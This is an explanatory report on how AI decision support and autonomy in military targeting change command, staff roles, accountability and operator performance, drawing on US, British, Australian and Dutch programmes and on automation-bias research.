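# Human factors and organisational change when AI gains autonomy in military command chains

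## Command, staffs and autonomy

A military command chain is the line of people through whom authority passes down and reports pass up. Armies are now putting artificial intelligence into it. Some software picks out targets in drone video, some proposes weapons or plans, and some machines have autonomy, meaning that they choose and carry out actions within set limits without continuous human direction. As systems gain autonomy, they take over work that officers and soldiers used to do, and the organisation has to decide again who makes decisions, who checks them and who answers for the results.

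A fire mission at Fort Carson, Colorado, shows the shift on a small scale. The US Army's 4th Infantry Division is testing Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a bundle of commercial software, computers and radios for running a division, at the base. Army Times' *Early drops of new Army command software delight artillerists in drill* (2025) reported that the division's older artillery software was so troublesome that its users had grown used to working around its faults. In the first exercise with the new system, in September 2025, a soldier observing from a hill found the target and used the software to send a request back through the network, and one howitzer fired one round.

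In the next exercise, that November, the division kept the observer and added a drone. The drone's video went to the cloud, and the people running the AI models downloaded it for a model to analyse. The division had spent the previous week training the model to label "hulks", old vehicles used as targets on the range, as tanks. The label then generated the fire mission. When a reporter asked whether a human still looked at the target before any decision to fire, Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, answered "Yep" and added that these were early days (U.S. Army, *Next Generation Command and Control*, transcript, 2025).

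Ellis said the model made the division faster but had no figure for how much. The model had only one target to find, and the soldiers had a fair idea where it was. The exercise therefore showed that the connection from drone to gun worked, but showed very little about how well the software finds tanks that an enemy has hidden. The software did change how targets are first noticed. Joseph Welch, the civilian executive leading the programme, told the same reporters that soldiers could throw out false detections quickly because they were no longer "searching everywhere". This saves effort, but if the chain relies on the drone alone, a person may never look at a tank the model misses.

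The system has grown since. In May 2026 the division used it across two brigades. Every forward observer had a device, and a fire support officer sent missions to the guns (Bailey and Walker, *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale*, 2026). After a further exercise in July with some 10,000 participants, Army officials declared the system ready to scale, while Ellis called it "functional but not optimized" (Military Times, *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale*, 2026).

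Britain has taken the software further along the chain. The British Army divides targeting into sensing a target, deciding whether to strike it, and attacking it with a suitable weapon. Its Asgard network uses AI to identify and rank targets and then suggest a weapon, so the software plays a large part in the deciding stage. At a presentation attended by the defence publisher Janes, a senior officer on the project said that work that once took hours or even days now takes seconds or minutes. This was only a summary, and such a wide range is hard to check.

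### Why command and control are two things

Soldiers tend to use "command and control" as a single phrase, and US doctrine defines the two together. The U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* gives the definition as "the exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated commander" over the forces assigned to a mission. Australian doctrine defines command and control separately, which is useful once machines are involved.

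The Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024) defines command as the authority that a commander lawfully exercises over subordinates by virtue of rank or assignment. Command has five elements. Responsibility covers the mission, the welfare of subordinates, the use of resources and the lawfulness of the force's actions. Authority is the legal right and power to direct people, and a commander may delegate parts of it. Decision-making is choosing among possible plans, usually with imperfect information. Leadership is getting people to carry out the plan, often by being present and sharing the danger. Accountability is answering for the outcome, whether or not the commander knew about, contributed to or was at fault for what happened. It can include criminal liability. Under Australian law, a commander is liable for subordinates' war crimes if the commander knew of them, or was reckless about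 them, and failed to take all reasonable measures in response.

Control is narrower than command, which is the authority to decide and direct, together with responsibility for the result. Formally, control is authority over part of a subordinate organisation's activities, including responsibility for implementing orders. In daily practice, people carry out command decisions through a repeating loop in which the headquarters issues direction, receives feedback, compares the situation with the plan and adjusts. Because control involves movement rates, fuel use and weapons effects, the Australian Defence Force treats it as more of a science than an art.

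Command belongs to one named person, but a headquarters can exercise much of control on that person's behalf, and so, in principle, can software. Kott and Alberts (2017), in *How do you Command an Army of Intelligent Things?*, predicted roughly this division. They expected machines to do well at control, because machines recalculate quickly and take no pride in earlier decisions, but to do badly at the parts of command that involve negotiating roles and earning trust. They also expected commanders to find it "infuriating" to state their intentions as formally as a machine requires. Language models have weakened that last prediction because they accept ordinary prose, although vague orders remain a problem for people and machines alike.

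A commander can delegate the authority to act to a subordinate or a machine, but remains accountable for what is done. Much of the difficulty with autonomy comes from this. A human subordinate also answers for what was done, so delegating to a machine removes a second accountable person.

### What a staff does

No commander can read every report, so staff officers gather information, prepare plans and orders, and coordinate for the commander. They also make routine decisions in the commander's name. The Australian Defence Force says a competent commander could do much of this work alone, but "very slowly". The Company Leader's *Standing at the Edge of Chaos and Logic* (2022) traces modern staffs to the expert advisers that armies began to take on when logistics, engineering and artillery outgrew what one general could master.

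Staffs tend to grow because more sections need more information, and handling it takes more people. A large headquarters decides slowly and gives off more radio emissions for an enemy to find, so armies hope that AI will let them run smaller ones. In Australian doctrine, however, the value of technology lies in giving people information they would otherwise lack, and expressly not in reducing the number of people in the process.

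The staff's central product is the running estimate, which US doctrine defines as a continuous assessment of whether the current operation is going as the commander intended and whether the force can support the operations planned next. It holds facts, assumptions, the state of friendly units two levels down, enemy activity and civil considerations. Above all, it should hold conclusions and recommendations, with the risk attached to each, but many estimates do not. *Staff Processes in Large-Scale Combat Operations Part 2* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), written by three US Army majors and an analyst who coach division staffs, complains that staffs present vehicle counts and percentages and believe this is what the commander needs to make a decision. In its analogy, if the facts are two, four and three, the commander wants to hear nine, and the staff should be able to show the working when asked.

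AI software that gathers and updates information relieves staff officers of a chore they often mistake for their job. When the software also draws the conclusion, an officer who did not do the analysis cannot explain the reasoning, and has to consult the software when the commander asks how the conclusion was reached.

### Telling people what, or telling them how

In mission command, commanders state the purpose and limits of a task and leave the method to subordinates. Centralised command, which the Australian Defence Force calls prescriptive, relies on detailed orders and close compliance. Information goes up to senior commanders, who make the decisions and send orders down. This is slow and fails when communications fail, but it is useful in some situations, such as offensive cyber operations or a stand-off where one misjudgement could be disastrous.

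Most commanders mix delegation with central control. Before the attack on the French village of Hamel in 1918, the Australian general John Monash wanted tanks to lead. His subordinates preferred a rolling artillery barrage with infantry in front, and Monash gave way because he thought either method would work and they would fight harder for their own plan. Once the battle began, he allowed no departures from the plan, and his troops took the position in 93 minutes.

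Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that a machine can be a subordinate in this sense. The commander would state an intent and its bounds, and the machine would work out the method. They contrast this with the more familiar demand for "meaningful human control", which they take to mean direct oversight with the power to intervene, and which they think wastes the autonomy that armies are paying for. Their argument is conceptual and rests on a vignette rather than a trial. They also acknowledge that not every principle of mission command carries over to machines. Drawing on earlier work, they find that competence and the acceptance of risk carry over, that intent, orders and initiative do so only in some settings, and that mutual trust does not.

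Initiative in a human chain of command depends on trust. A lieutenant uses initiative because the colonel will stand by an honest mistake, and the colonel allows it because the two share a sense of right and wrong. A machine doesn't need that backing, and the colonel can't count on it to share that sense of right and wrong, so the colonel has to rely instead on testing and on limits that someone writes into the system beforehand.

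It is also unclear whether the technology centralises or decentralises command. Hepworth and colleagues think the growing supply of data is moving armies towards decentralised command. The Australian doctrine warns that senior officers who can see everything through a network may be tempted to direct everything. The same video feed can have both effects, because it lets a platoon act without waiting for headquarters and also lets a general watch the platoon.

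### Who is affected, and at what level

A new system can affect individuals and teams differently. An individual, such as a drone operator or a brigade commander, may have a lighter workload or lose track of events. A team, such as a gun crew or a planning staff, may talk less, divide its tasks differently or lose a member whose job the software now does. A system can help every individual and still make the team perform worse, so the effects on individuals and teams need separate assessment.

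The level of war also matters. The field level consists of units in contact with the enemy, the operational level of the headquarters that run a campaign, and the strategic level of national military and political leadership. The US programmes Maven Smart System and Agent Network belong to the operational level. The division at Fort Carson is near the top of the field level: it commands thousands of soldiers, but its battles are part of a campaign run by a higher headquarters. A wrong label on a video feed at the field level wastes a shell, while a wrong assessment at the strategic level can start or widen a war, though there is usually more time to question it.

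### Approval, veto and delegation

A decision-support system informs or advises a human who makes the decision. Delegation means authorising a system in advance to act without approval of each action. *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World*, an article from the Australian Army's research centre, makes much the same distinction and gives an example of each. A computer calculates firing data for Australian gunners, and someone checks the result by hand against maps and safety traces before the gun fires. On warships, close-in defence guns such as Phalanx search for, track and shoot at incoming missiles at machine speed, within limits that people authorised beforehand.

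The gunners' procedure is good because the check is independent. Someone with a map can catch an error that someone looking at the computer's output would probably repeat.

Engineers and lawyers often speak of a human "in the loop", who approves each action, or "on the loop", who supervises and can veto. If the human does nothing, a system that needs approval does not act, while one subject only to a veto goes ahead. Under a veto arrangement, the action therefore proceeds when the supervisor is too tired, distracted or overloaded to respond. The same happens when the radio link is jammed, unless the designers have programmed the system to stop when it loses contact.

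Hepworth and colleagues, summarising earlier writing on human control, list what supervision of an autonomous system requires: training, a working means of intervention, predictable behaviour confirmed by testing, and a framework that fixes accountability. For intervention to work, they add, the operator must have enough time to understand the information and decide. Nobody has that long against an incoming missile, so the real human decision comes earlier, when an officer sets the limits and switches a defensive gun to automatic. Officers who approve a recommended strike without understanding the reasons for it have no real control over the decision, but will still take the blame.

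Writers disagree about how far delegation to AI should go. *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World* treats a human decision at the point of lethal effect as non-negotiable, and distinguishes defensive fire at objects from offensive fire at people. Hepworth and colleagues reply, in effect, that an enemy will cut the communications link on which constant human intervention depends. The disagreement is over whether limits written in advance can replace a judgement made on the spot. They largely can for missiles closing on a ship, but nobody has yet shown how to write such limits for a street where civilians and fighters mix.

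### Fitting the machine, the people and the organisation

Human factors is the study of how people perceive, decide and act when they work with equipment and each other, and the use of that knowledge in design. At Fort Carson, one human-factors question is whether a soldier at the end of a long shift notices that the "tank" on the screen is a wreck. Ellis and Welch both told reporters that the software reduces the mental load on soldiers. They offered no measurements to support this, though human-factors specialists do make such measurements.

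Human systems integration is the engineering discipline that fits a system to the number of its users, their skills and training, and their safety needs. The division's airspace cell illustrates the need for it. Several specialists sit together there, each with a separate machine that, according to Ellis, only one person may know how to operate. Ellis wants to combine the machines into one system that runs on any computer. Someone would then have to work out how many people the cell still needs, what each must know, and who would notice a conflict between an aircraft and a shell if the system stopped working.

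Change management is the planned work of moving an organisation's people, roles and habits to a new way of working, and its literature contains competing models. Ellis had asked for more than the old headquarters with faster computers. The division spread out its command posts and held its regular staff meetings across them, and Ellis found Wednesday's meetings very different from Monday's. Staff need to rehearse such habits, and the Australian Defence Force gives a new AI system as an example of something subordinates cannot be expected to handle in war if they have not practised with it.

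A command chain needs all three because a failure in any one can undo the others. A clear display is little help if the cell has too few people to watch it, and a well-staffed cell achieves little if the commander still waits for the morning briefing. The best evidence that organisation matters predates AI. In the Battle of Britain in 1940, German radars were more capable than British ones, but the Royal Air Force had a filter room where staff resolved conflicting radar reports, operations rooms that combined the results with sightings from observers, and sector controllers who guided fighters to meet the raid. Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding was responsible for the whole system. The fighter pilot Peter Townsend recalled that the Germans knew about the radar but never imagined that its reports were reaching pilots in the air.

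## Mapping which decisions move to the machine

Anyone bringing an AI system into a headquarters needs a written record of who decides what, made before the software arrives and again once it is in use. A table is enough, with a row for each decision and columns for who informs the decision-maker, who recommends, who decides, who carries the decision out, who can veto it and who answers for the result. Comparing the two tables cell by cell shows what changed, including any changes that nobody ordered.

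### Listing the decisions

The list of decisions should come from watching people work, since an organisation chart leaves out most small ones. Kott and Alberts divide the work into five functions, which help to find gaps in the list. Command sets goals, priorities, rules and constraints, and assigns roles. Sensemaking covers gathering data, working out what is happening, predicting what may follow and choosing a response. Execution coordinates actions and settles conflicts over resources. Situation monitoring tracks the results, and control adjusts the plan in response. A targeting cell that lists its own decisions will probably think of sensemaking but forget command decisions, such as which brigade has priority for a drone, which someone may change during a battle.

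The list also has to include decisions made before the weapon is switched on. Schraagen, in *Bounded Autonomy*, argues that writers on autonomous weapons focus too narrowly on what happens after that point. The targeting process beforehand can occupy hundreds of people for months. "Target selection" therefore has two meanings. People select a class of target when they write a loitering munition's parameters, and the munition selects a particular target when it circles over an area and finds, say, a radar that matches them. Schraagen compares ignoring the earlier choices to blaming a nurse for a medication error caused by the way the work was organised.

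The table therefore needs rows for who sets the target parameters, who accepts the software for use, who decides where and when it may run, and who switches it on. Schraagen goes further and concludes that humans remain in control because they set these limits. That argument is more convincing for a ship's gun than for a munition over a town.

### Filling in the columns

Each cell should name a post, such as "night-shift targeting officer", rather than "the staff", so that there is a specific person to question or train. The "decides" column should hold one entry per row. Kott and Alberts give three conditions for holding a decision right: competence to make the decision, the ability to deal properly with the others involved, and access to the necessary information. They wrote these conditions for people but also apply them to machines, which may meet one and fail another. In their account,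 software sifts large volumes of data faster and more evenly than people, who fall back on sources they know, but it is more likely to miss a clever deception. They also expected machines to struggle to explain their reasoning. Language models now produce explanations readily, but someone still has to check them against the data.

The veto column should also state how many seconds the person has to respond and what the system does if the person does nothing. Without that default behaviour, a reader cannot tell an approval from a veto.

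Next, whoever draws the table marks what the AI will do in each row. "AI-assisted" is too vague for this. The usual vocabulary comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, who split a task into four stages of information processing:

- acquiring information, such as pointing a sensor and collecting its images
- analysing it, such as labelling a shape as a tank or predicting where a convoy will be
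- selecting a decision or action, such as choosing which tank to strike and with what
- implementing the action, such as sending the order or firing.

Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. The scheme uses a ten-level scale for the third stage. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 a shortlist, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then reports, at level 8 it reports only if asked, and at level 9 it reports only if it decides to. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person. A small change in settings can move a system from needing a person's approval to acting unless the person vetoes it in time.

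### Why automate the early stages further

Parasuraman and colleagues judge a design mainly by its effect on human performance, and then by how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be. Those criteria make a fair case for automating the first two stages heavily and the last two more cautiously. A person can still catch a wrong label before anyone fires, and officers who choose between options themselves can explain their choice. The volume of data overwhelms people in the early stages, whereas choosing a target involves judgements about purpose and acceptable harm that a commander must answer for.

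The case has limits. It assumes that people will notice early errors, but they can hardly notice an error about a target that the software never showed them. Speed can also reverse the order, as with the naval guns that must fire before anyone can approve the shot. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that much of the experimental evidence on degrees of automation comes from students doing laboratory tasks.

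### A targeting process before and after

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System, a decision-support software system, through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In these exercises, soldiers identify possible targets, locate them, filter out those they may not lawfully strike, prioritise the rest, assign them to firing units and fire.

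Without Maven, people do every step by hand, from collecting data to matching munitions and granting permission. The software gathers data from many sensors, including satellites, and highlights images for analysts to review. It then passes the analysts' request to the people who choose targets, then to the firing units, and finally back to analysts who examine the damage.

Probasco leaves out operational details and does not say who holds which right, so the human posts in the table below and the software's role in matching weapons to targets are partly inferred. Some cells would be different for another headquarters.

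| Step | | Informs | Recommends | Decides | Carries out | Can veto | Answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | Before | Sensor crews | Image analyst | Senior analyst | Image analyst lists the target | Intelligence officer | Intelligence officer |
| | After | Software | Software highlights the object | Image analyst | Software lists the target | Intelligence officer | Intelligence officer |
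| Locate | Before | Sensor crews | Image analyst | Targeting officer | Clerk copies the coordinates | Fire support officer | Targeting officer |
| | After | Software | Software plots the position | Targeting officer | Software passes on the coordinates | Fire support officer | Targeting officer |
| Filter for lawfulness | Before | Intelligence officer | Legal adviser | Commander | Targeting officer | Higher commander | Commander |
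| | After | Intelligence officer, using the software | Legal adviser | Commander | Targeting officer | Higher commander | Commander |
| Prioritise | Before | Intelligence officer | Targeting officer | Commander | Targeting officer | Higher commander | Commander |
| | After | Intelligence officer, using the software | Targeting officer | Commander | Targeting officer | Higher commander | Commander |
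| Assign | Before | Firing units | Fires planner | Fire support officer | Radio operator sends the order | Airspace officer | Fire support officer |
| | After | Software | Software matches weapon to target | Fire support officer | Software sends the order | Airspace officer | Fire support officer |
| Fire | Before | Fire support officer | Targeting officer | Commander | Firing unit | Firing unit's commander | Commander |
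| | After | Software shows the request | Targeting officer | Commander | Firing unit | Firing unit's commander | Commander |

Almost everything that moves to the software is in the columns for informing, recommending and carrying out. The "decides" column changes little, since a human decides in all twelve rows and the deciding post changes in only one. The last column does not change. The same officers therefore answer for the same results, but they rely on work they no longer see anyone do.

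### Changes nobody ordered

In the "identify" rows, the image analyst used to propose and the senior analyst used to decide, so two people looked at each image. After the change, the software proposes and the image analyst decides, so only one person does. A shrinking cell has to lose someone, but the headquarters should decide knowingly whether to give up the second look.

In the "locate" rows, automation has removed a check that took place at handover. Clerks sometimes copy coordinates wrongly, and Probasco rightly lists the potential for error among the faults of the manual process. But a clerk can also ask why the coordinates fall in the middle of a village, even if the job description wouldn't mention it. Software that transfers coordinates perfectly will still pass on a wrong position. If the check was worth having, it has to be assigned to someone as a duty.

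For identifying, locating and assigning, software is listed under both "informs" and "recommends", so the human who decides has no independent source unless the headquarters provides one, such as a second sensor, a call to the firing unit or a hand check like the Australian gunners'. The same problem arises in the British Army's and US Army's newer systems wherever one product both finds the target and suggests the weapon.

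Limits on access to information can weaken a veto even when the right itself is unchanged. Maven can restrict data and alter the display according to a user's role or clearance, which makes it easier to share with allies. But an officer from an allied army might then have the right to object without being able to see the image that would give grounds for objecting. Whoever draws up the table should sit at each veto-holder's screen to check what it shows.

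An approval column filled in before the pace of decisions rose may describe a right that nobody has time to use. Probasco reports that army leaders hope firing units will make a thousand good decisions an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss. At that pace, one person would have 3.6 seconds for each decision, and ten people sharing the work would have 36 seconds, provided they had nothing else to do.

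A Dutch design for uncrewed patrol boats shows how an operator's role can shift from approving a system's actions to vetoing them. In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) adapted an eight-level scale from NASA and built trial screens for two of its levels. On one screen, the system proposed tasks and the operator selected among them. On the other, the operator set goals and could intervene while the system chose and carried out the tasks. Two naval experts worked through a scenario of rising urgency and did not prefer either level throughout. The researchers then combined the levels. In the new version, the system collects and interprets data largely by itself, proposes ranked actions and handles routine manoeuvres alone, but waits for a human before any safety-critical or escalatory act. Two other experts assessed this version.

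In the general description, the system takes such an act "only after human approval". In the detailed design, it also goes ahead when a visible countdown runs out. If the operator is busy with another boat at that point, the act proceeds without approval. The human therefore has a veto, although van Tuijn and colleagues call this mode "human-approved" and place the human "in the loop". They let planners lock critical tasks into this mode before a mission, but as they describe it, the lock only prevents a switch to the more autonomous mode and leaves the countdown in place. The design is still a concept, assessed by four people, so there is time to change the default. A table with a column for what happens when the human does nothing would have exposed the problem.

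### The objection that levels miss teamwork

Many human-factors researchers distrust levels of automation, and some would also distrust a table built on them. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019) summarises the argument from a journal's 2018 special issue. Neelam Naikar objected that levels record who does what, when a designer needs to know who can do what as conditions change. Christopher Miller thought that dividing a complex task into levels loses the detail of how a person and a machine negotiate over the work.

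Jamieson and Skraaning, who took part in the same exchange, give an example from highly automated nuclear plants. They needed to know whether one operator should interact with the automation privately or within hearing of the whole crew, and they found no useful guidance in research on levels of automation. A targeting cell faces the same question when one officer consults the software and the others see only the result.

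Practitioners have also had trouble applying levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US aviation report on several airlines that began with rigid levels and then dropped them, because pilots select the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features independently and in different combinations. They also describe a 2014 workshop at which a speaker asked engineers who automate oil drilling whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes. The workshop is weak evidence, but the airlines had tried levels in daily use. The Defense Science Board advised the Pentagon to stop trying to define levels of autonomy and look instead at how autonomy supports particular capabilities.

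Defenders reply that levels are a starting point. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others can address several of the complaints about its use in design. Kaber would use levels at the concept stage to find workable divisions of labour, and bring in other methods later. One of these, for use once there is a prototype to observe, is interdependence analysis, which examines how people and machines rely on each other in a shared task. Van Tuijn and colleagues combine the approaches from the outset by setting a level for each stage of a decision within a description of the whole team.

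The objection holds against giving a whole system a single number. Maven would need a high one for finding objects in images and a low one for judging lawfulness, and the average would describe neither. The objection is weaker when each row of the table has its own level, although even a good table shows only one moment in work that shifts from minute to minute. It helps if each row also notes who else depends on its result and how they learn of a change. The headquarters can also draw up a second table for when the network is down, naming who takes over each of the software's entries. Doing so can show, before the network fails, that the only person available to take over an entry is a planner whose post no longer exists.

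### Whether someone answers for every row

The last column is easy to fill in carelessly because "commander" is always a defensible entry. A better entry in each row lists the separate responsibilities of the people who design the system, the leaders who decide how to employ it and the operators who use it.

Designers are responsible for building a machine that operates only within its intended task and surroundings and can be disabled if it goes wrong. Leaders must have people and machine train together, include the machine in plans from the start, and set precise conditions for switching it on, with limits of time and place. Operators, who are closest to events, must judge before activating the system whether it suits the situation and whether armed force would be proportionate.

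Soldiers using Maven once noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it. Under "identify", the designers are responsible for stating the conditions in which the model works, the operators for reporting that its performance has dropped, and a leader for deciding whether to keep using it that day. The six steps have no row for the leader's decision or for choosing the algorithm, a choice that Maven leaves to its users and that nobody had to make when analysts did all the looking themselves. Both decisions belong in the "after" table, although the "before" table has no equivalent rows.

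The table also has no row for updates. The corps worked in 90-day cycles of development, testing and feedback with at least 21 software and AI companies, which a contractor, ECS Federal, added and removed. A model that an analyst has learned to read may therefore behave differently next quarter. Somebody has to accept each new version, and somebody has to answer for how one company's detector works with another's display, which neither company can do alone. The contractor can test the combination, but an officer should decide whether it is fit for a live operation.

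Dividing responsibility this way is risky because each group can blame the other two. Each row should therefore name one post that is accountable for the result, with the designers' and operators' duties listed beneath it. The officer who holds that post should read the row and agree to it before the system goes live. If the officer refuses because there is no time to check the software's work, the design is at fault, and the commander can slow the process, add people or leave that function switched off.

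## Effects on the individual commander and operator

Before the software arrives, the image analyst in the targeting table searches each picture and learns along the way what the area's roads, farms and vehicle parks normally look like. Afterwards, the analyst judges shapes that the software has picked out. This move from doing a task to supervising it changes how well people notice errors, how far they trust the machine, how much they know about the situation and how hard the work is.

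### When checking becomes optional

A supervisor can approve a software recommendation without gathering the information they would need to do the task by hand. Checking the recommendation takes effort and, when the software is good, rarely reveals an error. If the software mislabels one vehicle in a hundred, an analyst who opens every source image will find the label correct 99 times out of a hundred. Most people in that position start to check less, which saves time but makes them more likely to miss a serious mistake.

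The result is automation bias, which means following a machine's advice when it is wrong or missing what it fails to flag. At Fort Carson, an operator would make the first error by approving a shot at a mislabelled wreck, and the second by overlooking an unlabelled tank. Better software does not remove the problem. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites an earlier review which found that people made more of these errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

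Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting a machine's advice when the advice is right. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) listed earlier writers' explanations for it, such as a wish for perfect forecasts and a belief that algorithms cannot learn, and noted that most of this writing was based on anecdote. Logg and colleagues, however, found that people preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's in various estimation and forecasting tasks. They also pointed out that the best-known work on aversion concerns people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake. An officer's opinion of a new system may therefore depend heavily on whether the officer sees it fail in the first week.

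Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. An operator who plots contacts on a map by hand gains much of it from the plotting itself, while one who supervises software that does the plotting has to build it deliberately from a display that someone else designed. Supervisors usually notice that they lack it only when the software stops and they have to make a decision.

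AI autonomy shifts workload more than it reduces it. Commanders and operators search and type less but watch and judge more, and a quiet hour can end with a few minutes in which everything needs attention at once. A commander may also use the time saved for other duties, which leaves even less attention for the automated task. Studies of partially automated cars, which steer and brake while the driver supervises, show how uncertain the reduction in workload is. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed, with drivers' mental workload in some studies about the same as in manual driving.

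Leaving a person one real decision may help hold their attention. In the experiment reported in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets while the pilot kept control of weapon release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task in this arrangement than under full automation.

### Better routine work, worse recovery

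The standard earlier finding on these effects comes from a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues, which combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more within one stage of a task, or if it took over later stages, such as choosing an action. The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by automation and by performance, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A score of +1 means that performance always rose with automation, and -1 means that it always fell.

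More automation was correlated with better performance while the automation worked (+0.51), but with worse performance when it failed and people had to take over manually (-0.34). Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased (-0.29), although only five of the 11 experiments that measured it found a loss, and two found a gain. People tended to report less workload with more automation, but that result just missed statistical significance. Onnasch and colleagues call the pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls farther.

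They also found that the harm begins where automation moves from analysing information to selecting an action. In the six experiments where automation went past this point, the figure for routine work rose to +0.68 and the figure for recovery dropped to -0.90. The recovery figure is striking, but only two of the six experiments measured recovery, so it supports the advice to keep people choosing actions but falls far short of proving it.

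Only three of the experiments in the meta-analysis used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning raise a more fundamental objection: complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, so nobody can predict performance in a control room by extrapolating from laboratory tasks. They would rather study particular complex settings and draw design principles from those. The meta-analysis gives a headquarters good reason to rehearse a breakdown, but no way to predict how badly the rehearsal will go.

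### Cadets, civilians and unknown aircraft

Kahn and colleagues ran one of the few experiments on automation bias with military participants. In May 2025, they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from a nine-country survey that Horowitz and Kahn had run in 2022, all of whom were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They then judged ten more, with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and some features partly hidden. In the five harder cases, one feature could be hidden completely. After giving a first answer, participants usually received advice and could then keep or change their answer.

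The experiment had nine conditions. Eight were the combinations of three factors: whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the source had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right or wrong. In the ninth, participants heard that the team could not be reached, and they had no chance to revise.

The paper gives two sets of switching rates (how often people changed their answer) without explaining why they differ. The rates are 14% for cadets and 23% for the public in the summary tables, but 6.5% and 11.6% in the results text. The table below uses the lower set because only that one compares the conditions. In both sets, cadets switched a little over half as often as the public.

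| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched, all advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Switched, advice from AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Switched, advice from human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Switched, well-tested source | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched, source still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Counted as automation bias | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Counted as algorithm aversion | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |
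| Predicted rate of following wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last three rows cover only the easier aircraft, where participants could check the advice against what they saw. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias than similar civilians, but no less prone to aversion. They suggest that military education and familiarity with AI may explain the lower automation bias, but accept that they cannot prove it.

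The percentages for bias and aversion appear to be calculated from all 516 cases in which a cadet received AI advice on an easier aircraft, whether the advice was right or wrong. If 236 cadets saw five aircraft each and received AI advice four times in nine, there would be 524 such cases. About half of the advice was wrong, so cadets followed roughly 20 of 258 wrong recommendations, or 8%, which agrees with the predicted rate in the last row. That row is the better guide to how often bad advice misled people.

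The same arithmetic undermines the aversion figure, which implies that cadets "rejected" 229 of about 258 correct recommendations. They could have disagreed with that many only if nearly all their first answers were wrong. The count almost certainly includes cadets who answered correctly, received a matching recommendation and had no reason to switch, so it cannot show how much aversion there was, or that aversion was more common than bias. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

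The difference in bias is better supported, but it may have little to do with attitudes to AI. The public scored 52% in practice, about what guessing between two answers would produce. Someone who is guessing has more reason to take advice than someone who can do the task and thinks the advice looks wrong. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five practice aircraft give only a rough measure of skill, so some of the cadets' advantage could still come from being better at recognising aircraft. Knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who followed bad advice, which weakens the case that teaching officers about AI produced the result.

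The two surveys also took place three years apart, one before ChatGPT's release and one after. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising a wing shape requires no knowledge of technology. That is true, but people's willingness to believe an AI does depend on such knowledge. In addition, the cadets all came from a single institution, and 72% of them were men, compared with 43% of the public sample.

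The main limitation is that the cadets were students of about 22 who answered a 12-minute survey for a small amount of course credit. They had not commanded troops in combat and were not under fire. They also had not spent months using a system that was nearly always right, which is the experience most likely to make people stop checking. The design could not detect missed warnings because participants never had to notice a problem the adviser had not flagged.

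Cadets who received advice switched almost twice as often when told that its source, human or AI, was well tested. In the experiment, advice from sources with this label was no more accurate, so the cadets gained nothing by responding to it. In service, the same habit would help officers if the description of the testing were true, but would mislead them if a supplier exaggerated it.

*AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) reports, citing earlier research, that people in high-stakes settings accept automated recommendations 60 to 80% of the time even when these are demonstrably wrong. This is several times the rate Kahn and colleagues measured in either group. Acceptance depends so much on the task, the time allowed and the chance to check the recommendation that no single percentage should go into a planning document.

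### Soldiers who preferred a human source

Serving soldiers have shown the opposite tendency. The experiments in *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel with a replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The researchers found no automation bias. One of them, Shereshevsky (2026), reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

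This is stronger evidence about soldiers than the West Point survey, because the sample was larger and the task closer to the real one. But the strikes were simulated, and Shereshevsky warns that a single study has clear limits. A lower approval rate shows distrust of the software, but refusing a strike that would kill many civilians may be right whether software or an officer recommends it. Closing the gap shows that people came to trust the software as much as an officer, not that they became better at spotting its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues note that simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

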